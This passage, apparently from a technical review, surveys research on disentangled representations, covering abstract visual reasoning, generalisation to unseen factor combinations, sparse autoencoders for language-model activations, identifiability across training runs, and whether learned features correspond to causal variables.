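Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable benefit for simple classification tasks. van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) tried a harder task in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* Their puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common type of IQ test. Each is a 3 by 3 grid of pictures from dSprites or Shapes3D with the last picture missing, and a network has to choose it from six options. Within each row, one to three factors keep the same value while the others vary.

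If a representation stores hue in its own coordinate, that coordinate stays constant across a row of objects with the same hue. If it instead stores size plus hue and size minus hue, both coordinates change whenever the size does, so the network must first learn to combine them to recover the hue.

van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders with beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and DIP-VAE, then ten reasoning networks on each encoder's codes. During the first 20,000 training steps, encoders with higher beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores led to clearly more accurate reasoning. By 100,000 steps this strong relationship had disappeared, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted accuracy better. With enough practice a network can apparently undo the mixing of factors, but it cannot restore information that the code has lost.

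The benefit was therefore faster learning. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so even the first 20,000 steps used 640,000 puzzles. The task also suits the two scores that best predicted success, because both test what happens to a code when one factor stays fixed. The mutual information gap and the SAP score were only weakly related to accuracy. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with codes learned from pairs of pictures, and again found a benefit only when the reasoning network had seen few examples.

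### Unseen combinations of factors

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) removed some pictures from a dataset, trained VAEs, beta-VAEs and FactorVAEs on the rest, and tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing pictures. On dSprites they tried three kinds of gap:

- One narrow combination of all five factors, namely small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain angles.
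- Every square in the right half of the picture. The models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- Every shape in the right half.

All the models could reconstruct the missing ellipses. None could reconstruct the missing squares or fill the empty right half, however disentangled their codes were. Models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

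Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors. The decoder still failed to draw squares on the right, so a better encoder would not have solved the problem.

They also trained a model to change one property of a picture, such as its shape, to match a second picture. Training on this task, which requires the model to control factors separately, produced highly disentangled codes. The error in the table is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better pictures.

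| Pictures missing from training | Disentanglement score | Error on training pictures | Error on missing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| All combinations of certain values of some factors | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A whole range of one factor | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

*Lost in Latent Space* (2022) cites Schott and colleagues' test of 17 learning approaches as further evidence that disentanglement does not lead to this kind of generalisation.

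In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to draw one blurred spot at a given horizontal and vertical position. The training pictures included every horizontal and every vertical position, but no spots in a central region. When the input specified a central spot, the decoder drew several spots. It was blending training pictures that had the right horizontal position with others that had the right vertical position.

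Although the network's input was perfectly disentangled, its later layers mixed the two coordinates again, as measured by how close the coordinates' effects were to perpendicular at each layer. One remedy that worked was to make the network turn each coordinate into its own simple, picture-sized pattern before combining them. The other was to add training pictures of vertical and horizontal stripes, each of which shows one coordinate alone. For pictures N pixels wide, the number of examples needed then grew in proportion to N instead of N³. However, this was a toy task, and the second remedy requires a way to show one factor without the other, which is hard to imagine for the size and hue of a square.

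The range of training examples matters too. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to answer questions about computer-generated scenes, then tested them on objects with unseen combinations of properties such as shape, size and material. They report that even a network given every object's true properties did notably worse when training covered few combinations.

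They also compared two codes based on DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. The original code describes 256 patches of the picture, while an object-centric version has seven vectors, each meant to represent one object or the background. The second code separates the objects from each other, but not an object's size from its material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about unseen combinations in one of their three simulated worlds.

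| Question-answering network | Image code | Many combinations in training | Fewer | Fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Small | Objects | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Larger | Patches | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Larger | Objects | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Separating the objects helped the small network considerably. The larger network gained little or did slightly worse, and in the other two worlds the object code was never more than 1.6 points ahead.

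### What generalisation requires of a code

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) approached the problem from the other end. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they assume that a model does generalise to unseen combinations and ask what its code must look like. They consider properties with two values each, which simple linear classifiers read from the code. The classifiers must work on every combination and give the same probabilities whichever suitable set of examples they learned from. Under standard training, the code must then be a sum of one vector per property:

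code(red square) = v(red) + v(square).

Changing red to blue therefore moves the code by the same amount for squares and circles, and this movement must be perpendicular to the one that changes a square to a circle. The theorem doesn't require colour and shape to be statistically independent. It also doesn't require each to have its own coordinate, because rotating the whole code preserves the sums and the right angles.

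Image encoders such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINO satisfy these conditions only partly. Sums of this kind explained 40–60% of the variation in the relevant part of their codes, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Encoders with more of this structure were also more accurate on unseen combinations, but this is a correlation between models, and better training could have caused both the structure and the accuracy. The requirement that the probabilities match exactly is strict, and Uselis and colleagues describe it as an idealisation.

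*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) says the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation is still debated. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) identifies interacting factors as the hard case.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models face a similar problem. Such a model represents a piece of text internally as a list of often thousands of numbers, its activations, and a single number may be involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to split the activations into understandable features, such as "this text is in French". It computes a code f from the activations a and then reconstructs them:

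f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc) and â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned, and σ typically replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code's entries, which researchers usually call latents. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the largest latents. There are often far more latents than activations, but only a few latents are active for any one text.

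Sparsity is a different aim from independence. Two features that are active in the same 1% of texts are sparse but completely dependent. Variables can also be independent without being sparse, like two fair coin tosses. Sparsity differs from causal separation too, because the sparsity objective contains no graph and no mechanisms by which one feature could affect another.

When features occur together, sparsity can even favour the wrong code. Suppose a model's activations have one direction for forks and a perpendicular one for knives, each with strength 1, and texts mention the two in the same proportions as the restaurant photographs. An SAE could use one latent for each item, or it could use three latents: one for "fork and knife", one for a fork alone and one for a knife alone. Both codes reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has an average of only 0.55 active latents,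 compared with 1.0 for the first. With decoder directions of length one, the average penalty is also lower for the second code, at about 0.74 compared with 1.0.

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) also warn that an SAE's linear decoder may not suit the nonlinear structure of large networks. They prove that latent variables can be partly separated without assuming that the decoder is linear or the variables are independent, using only the pattern of which variables affect which observations. For example, a learner can separate the variables that affect two parts of a picture from those that affect only one part. This separates groups of variables, but it separates individual variables only if the pattern is varied enough.

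### Correlated features in language models

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than features. They trained an SAE with a single latent on simulated activations containing two features. When the features were independent, the latent represented one of them correctly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the latent mixed them, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative amount of the second.

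The reconstruction error causes this mixing. Suppose, ignoring the offsets, that the first feature occurs alone in 30% of texts and together with the second in 10%. A latent that represents only the first feature has an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses the second feature in the 10% of texts that contain both. If we tilt the latent's direction to include 0.3 times as much of the second feature as of the first, the error falls to about 0.07. A heavier sparsity penalty does not help in this case, because the mixed latent is active in exactly the same texts as the original.

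Using more latents reduces this mixing, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging, but can worsen feature absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for American cities may not activate on New York because a separate New York latent does.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a real language model, Gemma-2-2b, by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and measuring how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones. To correct for chance, they subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging occurred in all the SAEs they tested, which had between 128 and 65,536 latents, and was worst in the smallest. They suspect that hedging is one reason SAEs do worse than methods trained with labels, but they did not measure how much of the gap it explains.

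### Learning from pairs of texts

Pairs of pictures helped VAEs to separate correlated factors, and pairs of texts can do something similar for language models. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) apply the idea in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They assume that the activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac. For two texts with concepts c and c′, the difference in activations is then

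z′ − z = A(c′ − c),

so every concept that the texts share drops out. Their autoencoder reconstructs these differences while treating as few concepts as possible as changed.

They prove that this recovers the concepts that vary within pairs, up to order and scale, under several conditions. Each of these concepts must affect the activations in a way that no combination of the others could reproduce. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must also collectively include changes in all the others. Concepts may be correlated, but if a text's language and formality always changed together, the method could not separate them.

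The table gives the MCC between learned coordinates and labelled concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The first two datasets contain single words, and the others are real collections of prompts.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Four ordinary SAEs | Linear predictor trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.77 |
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.88 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.78 |
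| Refusing requests | 0.62 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90 |
| Flattering agreement | 0.71 | 0.52–0.63 | 1.00 |

The large advantage for correlated concepts supports the theory, but each pair in that dataset differed in only one concept, which makes separation much easier. The advantage on the real prompts was smaller. These codes also had as many coordinates as the model has activations, which can inflate MCC.

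### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

When the true factors are unknown, researchers can still check whether separate training runs produce the same features. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish this consistency from correctness in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. A model is statistically identifiable if different runs produce the same features, up to simple changes such as a rotation, and structurally identifiable if those features also match the true factors. Both definitions allow a small error. A method that always returned size plus hue and size minus hue would be consistent across runs without separating size from hue.

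Nelson and colleagues prove that if a decoder roughly preserves distances, and training determines the model's outputs, the codes from different runs nearly agree except for a rotation, reflection or shift. Linear ICA can often find the right rotation, so the remaining problem is much easier than general nonlinear ICA. For the codes to match the true factors as well, the model must reconstruct its input perfectly, the true function from factors to pictures must also roughly preserve distances, and the factors must be independent and non-Gaussian.

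They tested this method by training a plain autoencoder, without encouraging independence, and then applying linear ICA to its codes. The table compares modularity scores.

| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | Plain autoencoder, then ICA | Beta-VAE | Beta-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
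| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

ICA made a large difference on three of the four datasets, but almost none on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a real robot arm. The resulting codes were also more likely than the beta-VAE's to spread one factor over several coordinates. Nelson and colleagues used labels to choose the best settings and took the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE results from an earlier study. If the factors were dependent, ICA would have the same weakness as other methods that look for independent coordinates.

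The recipe also helped in biology. Microscope pictures of cells differ between experimental batches for technical reasons, which can hide the effect of switching off a gene. Nelson and colleagues took codes from a large pretrained model and trained classifiers to recognise treated cells in unseen batches. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.663 with the original codes, 0.690 after principal component analysis and 0.705 after adding ICA (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Replacing ICA with a random rotation gave 0.679, so the choice of axes mattered. The classifiers used decision trees, which examine one coordinate at a time and so benefit when useful information lies along single axes. Across six genes, adding ICA after principal component analysis raised the score by 0.004 to 0.025.

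### Two causal questions about a feature

People who interpret a model often test a feature by changing it and watching the output. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used biographies labelled by gender to find the direction in their autoencoder's decoder that best matched the labels. They then steered Gemma by adding this direction to its activations as it continued prompts about professions associated with men in the data. Female pronouns became more common, and this took weaker steering than with a feature from a published set of sparse autoencoders.

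This intervention on the model is good evidence that the direction affects which pronouns the model writes. Whether a feature corresponds to a causal variable in the world is a separate question. Suppose a network learns to predict the altitude of weather stations from their temperature, using observational records from the country where altitudes vary most. If we raise its temperature feature by one degree, the predicted altitude falls by about 141 m. The feature causally affects the prediction, even though heating a real station would not lower its altitude.

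No experiment on the network alone could correct this mistake. Passive records from that country fit either causal direction equally well, so training would produce the same network whichever direction was true, and that network would respond in the same way to every change in its features.

A feature can also match a causal variable without affecting the output. A network might encode a station's altitude in an early layer and never use it later. A linear predictor could recover the altitude from the activations, but changing the feature would leave the output the same.

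In their study of identifiability scores, Joshi and colleagues write that causal representation learning should recover factors that also behave as variables in a structural causal model, with predictable responses to interventions. Testing this requires changes in the world, or assumptions that replace them. If someone heated a weather station, a feature for temperature should rise and a feature for altitude should stay the same. A network that infers altitude from temperature would fail this test, because its altitude estimate would fall.
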